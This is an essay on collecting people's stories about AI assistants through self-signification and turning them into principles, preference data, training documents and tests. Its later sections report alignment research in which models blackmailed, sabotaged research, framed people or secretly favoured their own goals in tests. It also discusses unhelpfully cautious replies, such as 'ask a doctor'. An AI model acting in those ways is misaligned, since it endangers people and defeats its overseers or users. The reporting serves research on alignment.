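Self-signification lets tellers decide where each story belongs among the categories, which is one of the decisions researchers make when they code interviews. This is a substantial gain, since with 1,000 stories and six triads, tellers make up to 6,000 judgments that researchers would otherwise have made for them.

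Self-signification requires organisers to choose the categories before they see the answers, so they can't tailor the categories to fit. This makes biased sorting less likely, but it also makes a biased set of categories harder to correct. A researcher who notices an unexpected theme in a set of transcripts can add a category and code everything again, whereas a SenseMaker organiser would have to find the tellers and ask each of them for another dot.

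### Do experts and tellers read stories differently?

Snowden has repeatedly reported that experts and tellers interpret the same material differently. Writing for The Cynefin Co in 2015, he called the experts' readings "instrumentalist" and the tellers' "descriptive". An expert reading the story about the sedative, for example, might see a safeguard that developers should extend to other medicines, while the woman who asked might only record that the assistant put her grandmother's interests before her request.

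In a longer post for The Cynefin Company, Snowden adds that early judgment screens out solutions nobody was looking for. But neither post gives the number of stories, the experts' instructions or the size of the difference. The experts may also have had a different job from the tellers. Consultants hired to recommend changes will naturally read stories for something the client can change.

There is better evidence for the simpler claim that outsiders misread what people felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared writers' own labels for the emotions in their texts with labels from other people and from language models. Both people and models were poor at identifying the emotions the writers had reported, although the models almost always did better than the people. Human readers did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. This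 supports letting storytellers label their own feelings, but it doesn't test whether experts are more instrumentalist.

Tellers aren't the best judges of everything in their stories. The woman knows whether the chatbot's reply made her feel dismissed, but a pharmacist is a better judge of whether the painkiller was dangerous. If tellers use a triad to mark what caused an event, they are recording what they believe, which may be wrong.

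People can also misreport their own values. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a chatbot inferred people's values from a month of conversations. Its estimates correlated at about 0.58 with their answers to a standard questionnaire, and 5 of 20 participants preferred the chatbot's version. One had misread some of the questions. Another said that, because of Korean norms, she would "always pick something in the middle". If she did the same in a triad, she would put her dot in the centre whatever her story was about.

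### Weak data with a scientific look

*Making Sense of Complexity* also discusses whether the method could be accused of scientism. The economist Friedrich Hayek used the term for the uncritical use of natural science's techniques on social life, and the philosopher Susan Haack defines it as an inflated admiration for science that overlooks its fallibility. On this view, storing a teller's rough impression as 62.4 doesn't make it a measurement, and averages and charts make it look more exact than it was. The paper concedes that its "apparently quantitative diagrams" are impressive and warns readers not to overestimate them, although an earlier passage credits SenseMaker with the "statistical authority" of numbers.

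The charge is stronger against single dots than against averages. Suppose that mood and an unsteady finger move each weight by about 15 points at random. A difference of 10 points between two tellers would mean very little, but the average of 400 dots would be off by about 0.75 points. Organisers could measure this random variation by asking some tellers to place their dots again a week later.

Averaging can't fix a label that people understand differently. If half the tellers take "protecting someone" to mean preventing injury and the other half take it to include sparing someone's feelings, collecting more dots gives a more precise average of two different things. In *Participation and Ethical Reasoning in Text Based Research*, Bado advises researchers to establish a baseline of meaning with participants. Organisers could do this by asking a few tellers to explain each label in their own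 words.

Snowden agrees that a link between triads is not a correlation, but defends it as evidence of an "abductive link", a clue to a possible explanation. Weak numbers do little harm if people use the charts only to decide which stories to read, but they can mislead a manager who sees a cloud of dots in a presentation and treats it as a finding. Snowden warns that letting AI sort stories gives the results a "pseudo-objectivity", and a chart of dots can have the same effect.

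### Interpretation in the other methods

Every other method of collecting public values also requires interpretation, some of it before people contribute and some afterwards.

| Method | Before people contribute | After they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | Researchers word the questions and answers | Researchers decide, for example, how much worry counts as worry |
| Citizens' assembly | Organisers choose the experts and facilitators | Facilitators summarise the discussion and members approve the text |
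| Crowdsourced constitution | Researchers write the opening statements | Researchers merge statements and reword them as instructions |
| Ranking of sample answers | Researchers choose the prompts and answers | A model applies the rulebook and staff interpret the disagreements |
| Story collection | Organisers write the prompt and labels | Tellers place dots, then organisers choose clusters and quotations |

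Members of a citizens' assembly can reject a summary they think is wrong, which poll respondents can't do with a headline about their answers. Self-signification falls between the two because storytellers place the dots that show what their own stories mean, but usually have no say in the conclusion.

### When a language model does the reading

Nobody can read 80,000 interviews closely, so large projects increasingly use language models to code or summarise them. Poole-Dayan, Kessler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Applying Large Language Models to Characterize Public Narratives*, using speeches from a Harvard leadership course in which people tell a personal story to move others to act. Two experts marked 14 features, such as a challenge, a choice, hope or a value, sentence by sentence in eight speeches, and OpenAI's o3-mini did the same with the same codebook.

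The model's average F1 score was 0.80, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the model's marks that were correct with the share of correct marks that it found. The model was good at recognising when speakers were talking about themselves, facing a challenge or calling for action. It was weaker on urgency and on "dream" and "nightmare", the futures that speakers hope for or fear. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that words such as "I" and "now" signal the easier features, while speakers often only imply the harder ones. The harder features were also rare, so their scores are less reliable.

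The experts' disagreements are more worrying for a study of values. The two experts agreed 68% of the time on whether a sentence expressed a value, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.19. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 60% of sentences. Poole-Dayan and colleagues treated a feature as validly present if at least one expert had marked it. A high score therefore shows that the model found something an expert might also see, but not that it found what the speaker meant, because the speakers didn't code their own stories.

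O3-mini is now several generations old, and current models would probably score higher, but even a better model can't agree with both experts when they disagree with each other. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that correlations between models' and people's labels for stories are "typically low to moderate". Some of that disagreement may come from models' mistakes, and some from questions with no single right answer.

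Using a model also gives more power to whoever writes the codebook. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) argues that once models do the coding, the codebook becomes the main way to control quality, because it has to supply the expertise that human coders used to bring. As with triads, the important interpretation happens before anyone examines a story.

### Minority views in summaries

A model can also leave people out of a summary without misreading any of them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test of 18 models on two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. For each question, 1,000 Americans wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. The models summarised the opinions, and a separate model trained on human ratings scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each person.

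People who believed they were in a minority got lower scores with every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and most models represented these less well too, by an average of 0.03 to 0.04. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 or 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps.

The two definitions of a minority covered largely different people, with an overlap of under 10%. One person used AI to help ferment kombucha and didn't feel unusual, although the story was. Another used AI as a judgment-free place to talk about trauma and felt alone, but this use was common. A developer who protected only one of these groups would miss most of the other.

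These gaps are small, and the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with individual human ratings (about 0.48). The evidence that models underrepresent minorities is therefore stronger than the evidence of how much they do so. Average scores also reveal little about outlier stories, because a summary can score well even if it omits a dangerous exchange described by one person in 1,000. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which summaries with similar meanings could still suppress minority views.

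Models also tend to leave out arguments from experience when they write on the public's behalf. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared public comments on proposed US federal regulations with comments that models wrote about the same proposals. Arguments from experience made up 5.8% of people's claims but only 0.8% of those from GPT-5 mini. Arguments about what is right or wrong fell from 26.6% to 4.5%, and outright opposition from 30.4% to 5.1%. The models were writing new comments, so this doesn't show that they would remove such arguments from a summary. But it is a reason to be careful when a model fills gaps in someone's story, as Skeggs and colleagues' tool sometimes did.

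Self-signification offers some protection here, because the teller's dot stays on the chart, where an analyst may notice it, even if a summary omits the dangerous exchange. Snowden also objects that AI groups stories by their content, while tellers often put very different stories in the same place. A model sorting by topic might file the wedding story under travel, far from the sedative story, even though the two tellers placed their dots close together.

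### From "this happened to me" to "AI should do this"

Even if everyone agrees that the sedative story is about protecting someone, a developer can't conclude that assistants should ask whether a grandmother has consented. The dot records what mattered in the story. The woman may have put it there because she thinks the assistant was right to protect her grandmother, or to complain that protection was its reason for not helping. The software stores the same three numbers in either case.

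The woman could have been furious and still think the assistant was right, so asking how she felt doesn't settle the matter. The philosopher David Hume is known for arguing that a description of what is doesn't by itself establish what ought to be. Getting from her story to a rule also requires a value, such as that adults should know what they are swallowing. If she doesn't state that value, whoever writes the rule has to supply it.

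A story collection could reduce this guesswork by asking about the event, the teller's wishes and the general rule separately. The woman with the heart tablets might answer as follows:

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| What did the assistant do? | It told me to ask a doctor |
| What should it have done for you? | Explained the risk, so I could decide whether to wait |
| What should it do for anyone who asks this? | Explain the risk to adults, but be more careful with a 14-year-old |

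Her third answer has less authority than the first two because it is an opinion about people she has never met. But it is still her own opinion rather than a developer's guess based on a dot.

Self-signification lets the person who tells a story interpret it, but the people with the most at stake may not have told one. The grandmother needed protection because she would have swallowed the sedative, but only her granddaughter told the story and placed a dot.

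In aid programmes, the organisation itself often supplies the norm. The guide that Guijt and colleagues wrote for CRS includes a triad marked with "the desired pattern during the program's lifespan". This is reasonable for a charity that wants farmers to depend less on loans, but less suitable for a company asking the public what its model should do, because the company is supposed to learn the desired pattern from the public.

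Telling a story can also change what people then say should happen. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to rate how harmful they found ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Sixty of them first talked to a chatbot about their own experience, and it turned the conversation into a micro-narrative for them to review. Their ratings averaged 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for those who went straight to the posts.

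Their ratings also varied more. Munir and colleagues take this as evidence that the conversation brought out different experiences and didn't just push everyone towards the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But the ratings would also have spread out if some people had picked up a hint about the wanted answer and others had ignored it. Either way, people who tell a story before saying what AI should do may answer differently from people polled without telling one first. Organisers could measure the difference by asking a random half of the tellers the question before their story.

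### Ways to check an interpretation

To find out how much the signifiers shape a result, two teams can write rival sets and give each set to a random half of the tellers. An AI company might write one and a patients' organisation the other. If both sets lead to the same conclusion, it probably doesn't depend on the company's framing. The Zimbabwean researchers instead designed their signifiers with adolescent girls and adults from the community. This can catch labels that make no sense to tellers, but it can't show how different labels would have changed the answers.

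Software can also vary the corner in which each label appears, in case people favour the top of a triangle or the side nearest their thumb. With 500 tellers for each of two arrangements, the share of dots near a given label could differ by up to about six percentage points by chance. A larger gap would suggest position was affecting the answers.

A second group can interpret the same stories without seeing where the tellers put their dots. Snowden recommends giving a cluster of stories to another group, having them answer the same signifiers, and then asking why the two groups differed. Several people then judge the same material, as Stephen Bounds wanted. For an AI project, the second group could include people in the grandmother's position. If they put the dots in different places, the developer has found a disagreement that the original chart didn't show, though neither group is necessarily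 wrong.

Models are also useful as additional readers, provided that people read first. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), two researchers coded interview transcripts before a group of models applied the approved codebook to look for anything the researchers had missed. This order makes it less likely that people simply accept a model's interpretation. The researchers then took their framework back to the interviewees.

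Showing tellers the conclusions drawn from their stories can expose misreadings, but their agreement doesn't prove the conclusions are right. In the study Yun and colleagues describe, some people found the chatbot's reasoning about their values so persuasive that they changed their view of themselves on the spot. It would be safer to have tellers write down what they think a developer should learn from their story before showing them the developer's version, and to give them an easy way to reject that version.

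Organisers can also test a conclusion on new people. In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) used AI interviews to find out how Americans thought new government policies would affect the country, then checked the results with a fixed-choice survey. In another set of interviews, people mentioned pets as a source of meaning in life about as often as religion, and a questionnaire writer might easily have left pets out. An AI developer could likewise turn "explain the risk to adults" into a survey question and put it to people who had not contributed a story.

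## How could stories be used to train a model?

The woman who asked about the heart tablets may have written, along with her story, that the assistant should explain the risk to adults. Her contribution won't change the assistant's answers until the developer turns it into something usable in training or testing. There are at least five ways to do this.

| Use | What the developer starts with | What it does | What it gets | Main way it can fail |
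|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Clusters of stories and what the tellers wanted | Drafts a rule and checks it with people | A line in a constitution | The rule loses the details that made the stories useful |
| Case library | Stories with a judgment of the assistant's reply | Shows the model similar stories when a new request arrives | Answers guided by precedents, from an unchanged model | The software finds a story that only looks similar |
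| Ranked answers or scoring guides | Situations from the stories | Writes several replies to each and asks people to judge them | Preference data | Judgments about different situations blur into an average |
| Training documents | Situations and reasons from the stories | Writes texts in which an assistant acts well | A model that has read many good examples | The model acts well only in situations like those in the texts |
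| Tests | Stories kept out of training | Puts the situations to a finished model | A list of failures | The model passes but behaves badly elsewhere |

A developer can combine these uses, but a story that it has trained on no longer makes a fair test.

### Writing a rule from four stories

In the invented example about relatives' health, tellers who asked for a timetable of a mother's tablets or a summary of a father's test results put their dots near "doing what I asked". Those who asked about the hidden sedative, or about a father with blackouts and the drive to a wedding, put theirs near "protecting someone who could be hurt". The ordinary average of the dots gave the two ideas equal weight.

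A developer might turn that average into the rule "Give equal weight to doing what the user asks and to protecting people." The rule fits none of the four. The man with the timetable would get warnings he didn't need, while the man planning the drive might get his directions with a mild caution at the end.

A better rule would use the difference between the clusters: "Do what the user asks, but if this could put someone else in danger, raise the danger first." The assistant would then give the timetable and the test results without a lecture, but would ask about the blackouts before planning a route.

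The rule's condition has to concern the effect of doing what the user asks. All four stories involve a relative whose health is a concern, so a rule about "requests that affect a vulnerable person" would cover all of them. The assistant would then question the man who only wanted a timetable, even though an accurate timetable makes his mother safer.

The developer drew this condition from the four stories, so its fit with them doesn't test it. New participants can test it on situations where a slightly different rule would give a different answer. For example, a woman might ask how to hide vegetables in her grandmother's soup, which is secretive but harmless. If people still want the assistant to ask whether the grandmother has agreed, consent matters as well as danger. Or a man might ask for a mountain route he plans to walk alone in a storm. If people want a warning there too, the condition's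 "someone else" is too narrow.

The story about the heart tablets shows another gap in the rule. The rule applies because the father could have been hurt, but an assistant could follow it by telling his daughter to see a doctor, which is the reply that didn't help her. The rule should add that explaining a danger is often the best way to help.

*Collective Constitutional AI* showed that a developer can train a model on the public's principles, which participants wrote as general statements. No published experiment appears to have compared such principles with ones drawn from stories. The "Religious Adherence" card in the moral graph study shows how much of a story can be lost when it is turned into a principle.

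### Keeping the stories as cases

A developer could also keep the stories whole. For each new request, software would find similar stories in the collection and add them to the model's prompt. OpenAI draws a related comparison with law, where a written constitution can't anticipate every case and courts settle the difficult ones. The Model Spec already includes a small number of worked examples, mostly hard requests near the border between two decisions. They usually pair a reply that follows the Spec with one that breaks it.

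A micro-narrative supplies only part of such an example. The wedding story provides the bad reply, but someone still has to write the good one and explain why it is better. Most stories lack the decision and reasons that make court judgments useful as precedents.

Finding the right story is also difficult. Suppose a user wants help hiring a van for an uncle who has seizures. The wedding story is the relevant precedent, but software that matches topics might return complaints about van hire. Matching by the tellers' dots would avoid this, but the new request has no dot, so a model would have to guess where to place one.

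Klingefjord and colleagues demonstrated something similar by having GPT-4 look up values cards during a conversation about Ritalin, but one demonstration can't show whether the cards improve replies in general. Nobody appears to have tested a library of the public's own stories.

### Turning a story into scored answers

To produce preference data, the developer would remove the names from the wedding story and turn it into a request from a son who wants a route for his father and mentions the blackouts in passing. The developer would then write several replies and ask people to rank them or rate the criteria for a good reply.

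In this invented example, 16 people rate each of three criteria, and the developer uses the *CoVal* formula, which doubles the average rating when there are 16 raters.

| Criterion | Average rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the blackouts before anything else | 7 | 14 |
| Helps the father get to the wedding | 5 | 10 |
| Lectures the son about his duty | −6 | −12 |

A reply that raises the blackouts and suggests that someone else drive scores 24. One that cheerfully plans the drive scores 10, and a refusal that mentions the blackouts and lectures the son scores 2. The dangerous reply outscores the refusal because the points are added together, so a helpful feature can make up for a dangerous omission. A developer that trained on these scores would need a separate rule that no amount of helpfulness could outweigh.

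The timetable needs its own scoring guide because a reply that began with the mother's health problems would lose points there. If the developer pooled the ratings from both situations, "raises a health problem first" would get a middling score, and the model would again learn an average that suits no one.

The closest evidence for this use comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in fictional situations where an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers then had Claude write conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and gets a thoughtful answer. Training on a small set of these conversations cut the rate to about 1%, even though the AI in them only advised users and faced no dilemma of its own.

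Most of the improvement depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate rose to 19%. It rose only to 2% when they left out the step that improved the users' questions. This is discouraging for story collectors, because a story mainly supplies the question. But the second test only left the questions unpolished, so it doesn't show whether real dilemmas would work better than invented ones.

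### Early attempts to learn values from stories

Researchers have been trying to teach machines values through stories for at least ten years. Riedl and Harrison (2016) proposed in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* that an AI that could understand stories could learn a culture's unstated values. *Story Time*, from the US Office of Naval Research, gives the example of a robot that has to collect a prescription as fast as possible. The robot might decide it is quickest to take the medicine and leave, but people's stories about pharmacies mostly involve waiting in line.

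In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl built a system called Quixote that used example stories to create a reward function, a formula that gives a software agent points for its actions. They tested it in Pharmacy World, a small simulated grid that is far simpler than a conversation about a sick parent. One advantage of using stories is that storytellers don't need to know how the agent's world works, as Harrison and Riedl (2016) point out in a paper also called *Learning From Stories*.

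Most stories don't state which behaviour is right. Frazier, Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, avoided this problem by using *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always does something wrong, so the behaviour is already labelled.

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, used real stories that readers had already judged. They gathered 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users' 626,714 judgments served as the labels. In one anecdote, the writer closed the door on a salesperson before he could speak, and all seven people who judged it blamed the salesperson. This method is the reverse of self-signification, because the teller asks strangers what the story means.

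Lourie and colleagues trained models to predict how the judgments on each anecdote would divide. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best model scored about 0.31 and people scored 0.49. The researchers estimated that no predictor could score more than about 0.71 because users disagreed so much. When asked which of two actions, each described in a short phrase, was less ethical, the best model scored 0.78 and people scored 0.80. The researchers concluded that the models of 2020 struggled more with complicated stories than with simple moral judgments.

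A 50% prediction can mean either that people are very likely to be evenly split or that the model's estimate is highly uncertain. Lourie and colleagues also changed the last step of their models so that the output showed which was the case. A developer might then leave a divisive question to each user, but collect more judgments where the estimate is uncertain.

### What went wrong with Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, an online model that gave moral verdicts on whatever people typed. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) reports that Delphi's training data included the short dilemmas from Scruples but not the full anecdotes. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white Americans working for online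 task services.

Delphi could take some context into account. It labeled killing a bear to save a child acceptable but killing one to please a child wrong. On new examples from the same collection, it matched people's judgments 92.8% of the time.

Visitors soon found much worse answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that people easily got Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts, and that the website added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but called $15 billion wasteful. Its 92.8% accuracy on ordinary examples did little to prevent bad answers to the strange questions that the public asks.

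Jiang and colleagues later tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right. Its answers denied the right in 1.3% of cases, rising to about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people. Collecting extra judgments on questions it had got wrong cut the overall rate to 0.7%. In another version, the researchers combined Delphi's outputs with ten general moral rules. They concluded that explicit principles and people's judgments of cases should correct each other, as the philosopher John Rawls had recommended for human reasoning.

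Talat and colleagues object to averaging moral judgments at all. The average of a crowd's guesses about the weight of an ox can be accurate because the ox has a weight, but a moral question has no such answer, and the average tends to repeat whatever the majority believes at the time. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of what people think, but Talat and colleagues reply that a machine that judges new situations is telling people what to do. They are right about any model that advises users. A developer has to choose a default, but it can also record who disagreed and why, which a single verdict doesn't show.

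### Documents about well-behaved AI

More recent work changes the pretraining text, which a model learns to predict before it is trained as an assistant. This enormous body of text includes novels and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and the model may imitate those systems when it later acts as an assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and varying only the text about AI.

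The researchers used language models to write news reports, research papers, science fiction and film plots in which an AI faces a difficult choice. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then tested models on questions with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action on questions with and without matching documents.

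| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

After both models were trained further as assistants and told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model initially trained with the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. Adding the good examples lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Including them only in the last 1% of the initial training worked almost as well as including them throughout.

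These are large effects, and the questions without matching documents show that the model hadn't just memorised answers. But the models were small, the researchers trained only one of each kind, and choosing between two written options is much easier than acting well over a long task.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the approach also helps larger models. When they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, its rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to their other documents reduced various kinds of misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were unrelated to blackmail. They showed an AI handling difficult conversations calmly and described its reasons. The researchers don't know whether those features mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

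Anthropic researchers have also tried model spec midtraining, which adds documents about a model's rulebook late in its initial training. Documents that explained the values behind the rules prepared a model for new situations better than documents that gave only the rules.

OpenAI got a much weaker result. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, it tested 230,000 of the documents that Tice and colleagues had released on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy of the model was trained on the good examples, another on the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but had no safety training.

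On the original two-option questions, the copies came out in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In most of the more realistic conversations, the copy trained on text about bad behaviour did as well as the one trained on text about good behaviour, and both did at least as well as the third. The copies showed no clear difference when they acted as agents. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about the subject may have made the models more alert to it. Tice and colleagues saw a similar result, in which the model trained on bad examples later became better behaved than the one trained on ordinary web text.

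AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training matters far more than pretraining, since Claude 4 mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained and not like a film villain. However, Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened because their safety training was almost entirely chat, so when they acted as agents they fell back on what they learned in pretraining. If so, these documents help most where later training has gaps, and outlier stories could help developers find them.

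### A million human authors

Language models wrote the documents behind all of these results, so the results don't show that the public's stories would improve a model. A 2026 proposal would have members of the public write such documents instead, giving a model "a million authors". Supporters argue that people would supply more varied situations than a language model does, and that a capable model might recognise machine-written stories as artificial and discount them. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has tested them with stories from the public.

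The shortness of personal stories is a practical problem. Anthropic's 12,000 stories contained about 30 million tokens (words or parts of words), or about 2,500 each. The story from the woman in Niger was about 130 words long, or roughly 170 tokens. Matching the size of Anthropic's set would take more than 175,000 stories of that length, which is over twice the number of people in Anthropic's interview study.

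Micro-narratives are also the wrong kind of text, because many of them describe an assistant that did badly. The OpenAI result suggests that bad examples may do little harm, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that. The developer could ask people to write about an assistant behaving as they would like, but they would then be writing fiction instead of reporting their experience. It could also have Claude rewrite the wedding story so that the assistant notices the blackouts. That would probably improve the text, but the public's contribution would shrink as Claude rewrote more of it.

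A fair experiment would train one copy of a model on machine-written stories, another on the same amount of text written by the public, and a third on machine-written stories about situations that the public had described. If the third did best, the developer would need people to describe their experiences but not to write the stories.

### Holding stories back as tests

Testing requires less from a story than the other four uses, because the story only has to describe a situation and what was wrong with the reply. The developer removes identifying details, gives the situation to the finished model, and has the teller or other people judge the answer.

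Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethics of language models and found that researchers mainly check whether models match people's judgments of carefully prepared scenarios. These scenarios usually make the moral problem obvious. In a real story, the father's blackouts may come up between the hotel booking and the choice of present, so the model also has to notice them.

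The developer can learn more by changing one detail. Suppose the father had blackouts years ago and his doctor has since cleared him to drive. If the model's output still opposes his driving, it is a response to the word "blackouts" rather than the danger.

If a model handles 200 such situations without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1.5% of all such situations. This holds only if the 200 are a random sample of the situations that matter. Volunteered stories are not a random sample, so the test is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out.

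Anthropic's experience shows why these stories should stay out of training. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling its blackmail test, the model almost never blackmailed anyone. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike the test, a problem that the good test score had made harder to see.

### When a constitution gives reasons

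Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which emphasises reasons, is part of a wider move away from lists of rules. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Spec around five values and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, because more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

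This means developers need reasons from the public. A popular statement such as "AI should be respectful" doesn't help a model with a case that the people who wrote it didn't foresee. In the story of the heart tablets, "ask a doctor" was poor advice because the woman had to decide that night and couldn't reach a doctor until Monday. A model that learned this reason could still send someone to a doctor on a weekday morning, and could apply the same reasoning to a legal question on the evening before a hearing.

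Anthropic's results support including reasons in training examples. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI didn't take a tempting but unethical action reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. But Claude wrote these explanations, and people's reasons may be less useful. People often make their reasons neater after the fact, and two people may give opposite reasons for the same answer.

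Votes and explicit rules are still useful alongside reasons. A developer still needs to know whether most people accept the woman's reason or think a chatbot should never discuss drug interactions. OpenAI argued in March that written rules let the public tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice. An unhappy user can also point to a broken rule much more easily than to poor judgment.

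### Permission to train

Someone who agrees to share a story with researchers hasn't necessarily agreed to let a company train a model on it. People who post about a quarrel on Reddit want strangers' opinions, and they probably don't expect their posts to be used as data for machine ethics. The ethics statement in *Scruples* warns against applying one community's norms to another but doesn't discuss the posters' consent.

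Posters sometimes edited their anecdotes after reading the replies, which could have given away the verdict. Lourie and colleagues therefore used the original text, which an automated account had saved in the comments. This was good experimental practice, and they filtered out deleted posts, but a detail about a friend could remain in the dataset after the poster had edited it out.

Paying people doesn't settle the matter either. Talat and colleagues point out that the workers whose judgments trained Delphi had no control over its later verdicts. By contrast, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) thanks Highlights Magazine for permission to use and release the comics. The magazine had more say over the use of its comics than thousands of people had over the use of what they wrote about their own families.

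The five uses carry different risks for tellers. A principle such as "explain dangers to adults" reveals nothing about the woman or her father. A case library holds her full story, but the developer can delete it if she changes her mind. Once a model has trained on the story, deleting the file doesn't remove what the model learned, and the model might repeat details that someone recognises. Tests can stay private, but the developer has to keep them for years if it wants to compare one model with the next.

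A consent form should therefore ask about each use separately. The woman might let the developer write a principle from her story and test models with it, but not train on her words. The form should also give a deadline for withdrawing from the next round of training and state whether the developer may use the story for later models.

Her father's privacy matters too, because the story mentions his medicines and he may not know that she told it. Organisers can't ask everyone who appears in a story for permission, but they can ask tellers to leave out names and change details about other people themselves before giving the text to any model. Here they can remove his age and town without losing anything the story needs, but they have to keep the heart tablets because those are the reason to explain the risk.

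## Can stories settle a disagreement, or only inform the people who do?

A consent form lets the woman who asked about heart tablets control how a developer uses her story, but it gives her no say in the rule the developer adopts. Other people's stories may support a different rule. Suppose a man writes that a chatbot described the risks of his mother's heart tablets so vividly that she stopped taking them and ended up in hospital. Both stories can be true, and both tellers might put their dots near "protecting someone who could be hurt", even though the woman wants the assistant to explain more and the man wants it to explain less.

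Collecting more stories wouldn't settle this. If 60 people told stories like hers and 20 told stories like his, the developer still wouldn't know how many unanswered questions are as bad as one stay in hospital.

### What discussion adds

A citizens' jury, a smaller version of a citizens' assembly, could do more to settle the disagreement. A pharmacist could tell the jurors which combinations of drugs are dangerous, and a doctor could tell them how often people stop taking a medicine after reading about its risks. After hearing the man, the woman might accept a shorter explanation, and he might accept one that began by telling people not to stop their tablets. The jurors would have to find wording that suits everyone who asks, and if they still disagreed, they could vote.

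Triads also make people weigh ideas against each other, but each teller does this for a single past event, and nobody has to reconcile the results.

Researchers have studied discussion most carefully in deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. A random sample of people answer a set of questions, read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the same questions again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) summarises earlier findings that participants learn about the subject, that their average opinions often change substantially, and that they can become less polarised on complex policies. However, *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that participants don't have to reach a shared conclusion. The poll therefore reports the percentage of participants who hold each view after learning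 more, rather than making recommendations as a jury or assembly does.

### Does discussion really change minds?

People may change their answers simply because they are asked twice. To separate this from the effect of discussion, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, used two online deliberative polls run by Stanford with Meta. Organisers had randomly assigned some people to a control group that answered both surveys without a briefing or discussion. The 2023 poll, with 1,529 people, was about rules for generative AI.

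Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether discussion changes who agrees with whom. If three people rate the statement "chatbots should explain drug risks" from 0 to 10, discussion could change their ratings in at least two ways.

| Person | Before | After, if the order stays the same | After, if the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Carl | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Both outcomes contain the ratings 4, 5 and 7, so the published totals would be identical. But in the last column Ana has gone from the strongest opponent to the strongest supporter. A statistic called Kendall's tau captures the difference by checking, for each pair of people, whether the same person still gives the higher rating. Leaving ties aside:

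τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

If the order stays the same, τ is 1. In the last column only Ben and Carl keep their order, so τ is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33.

On 93% of the 44 questions about generative AI, τ was lower among people who had deliberated than in the control group, so deliberating reshuffled opinions more than answering twice without discussion did. Opinions in the control group consistently converged, whereas discussion narrowed disagreement on some questions and widened it on others. A group that has to act after a discussion will therefore often still need a vote.

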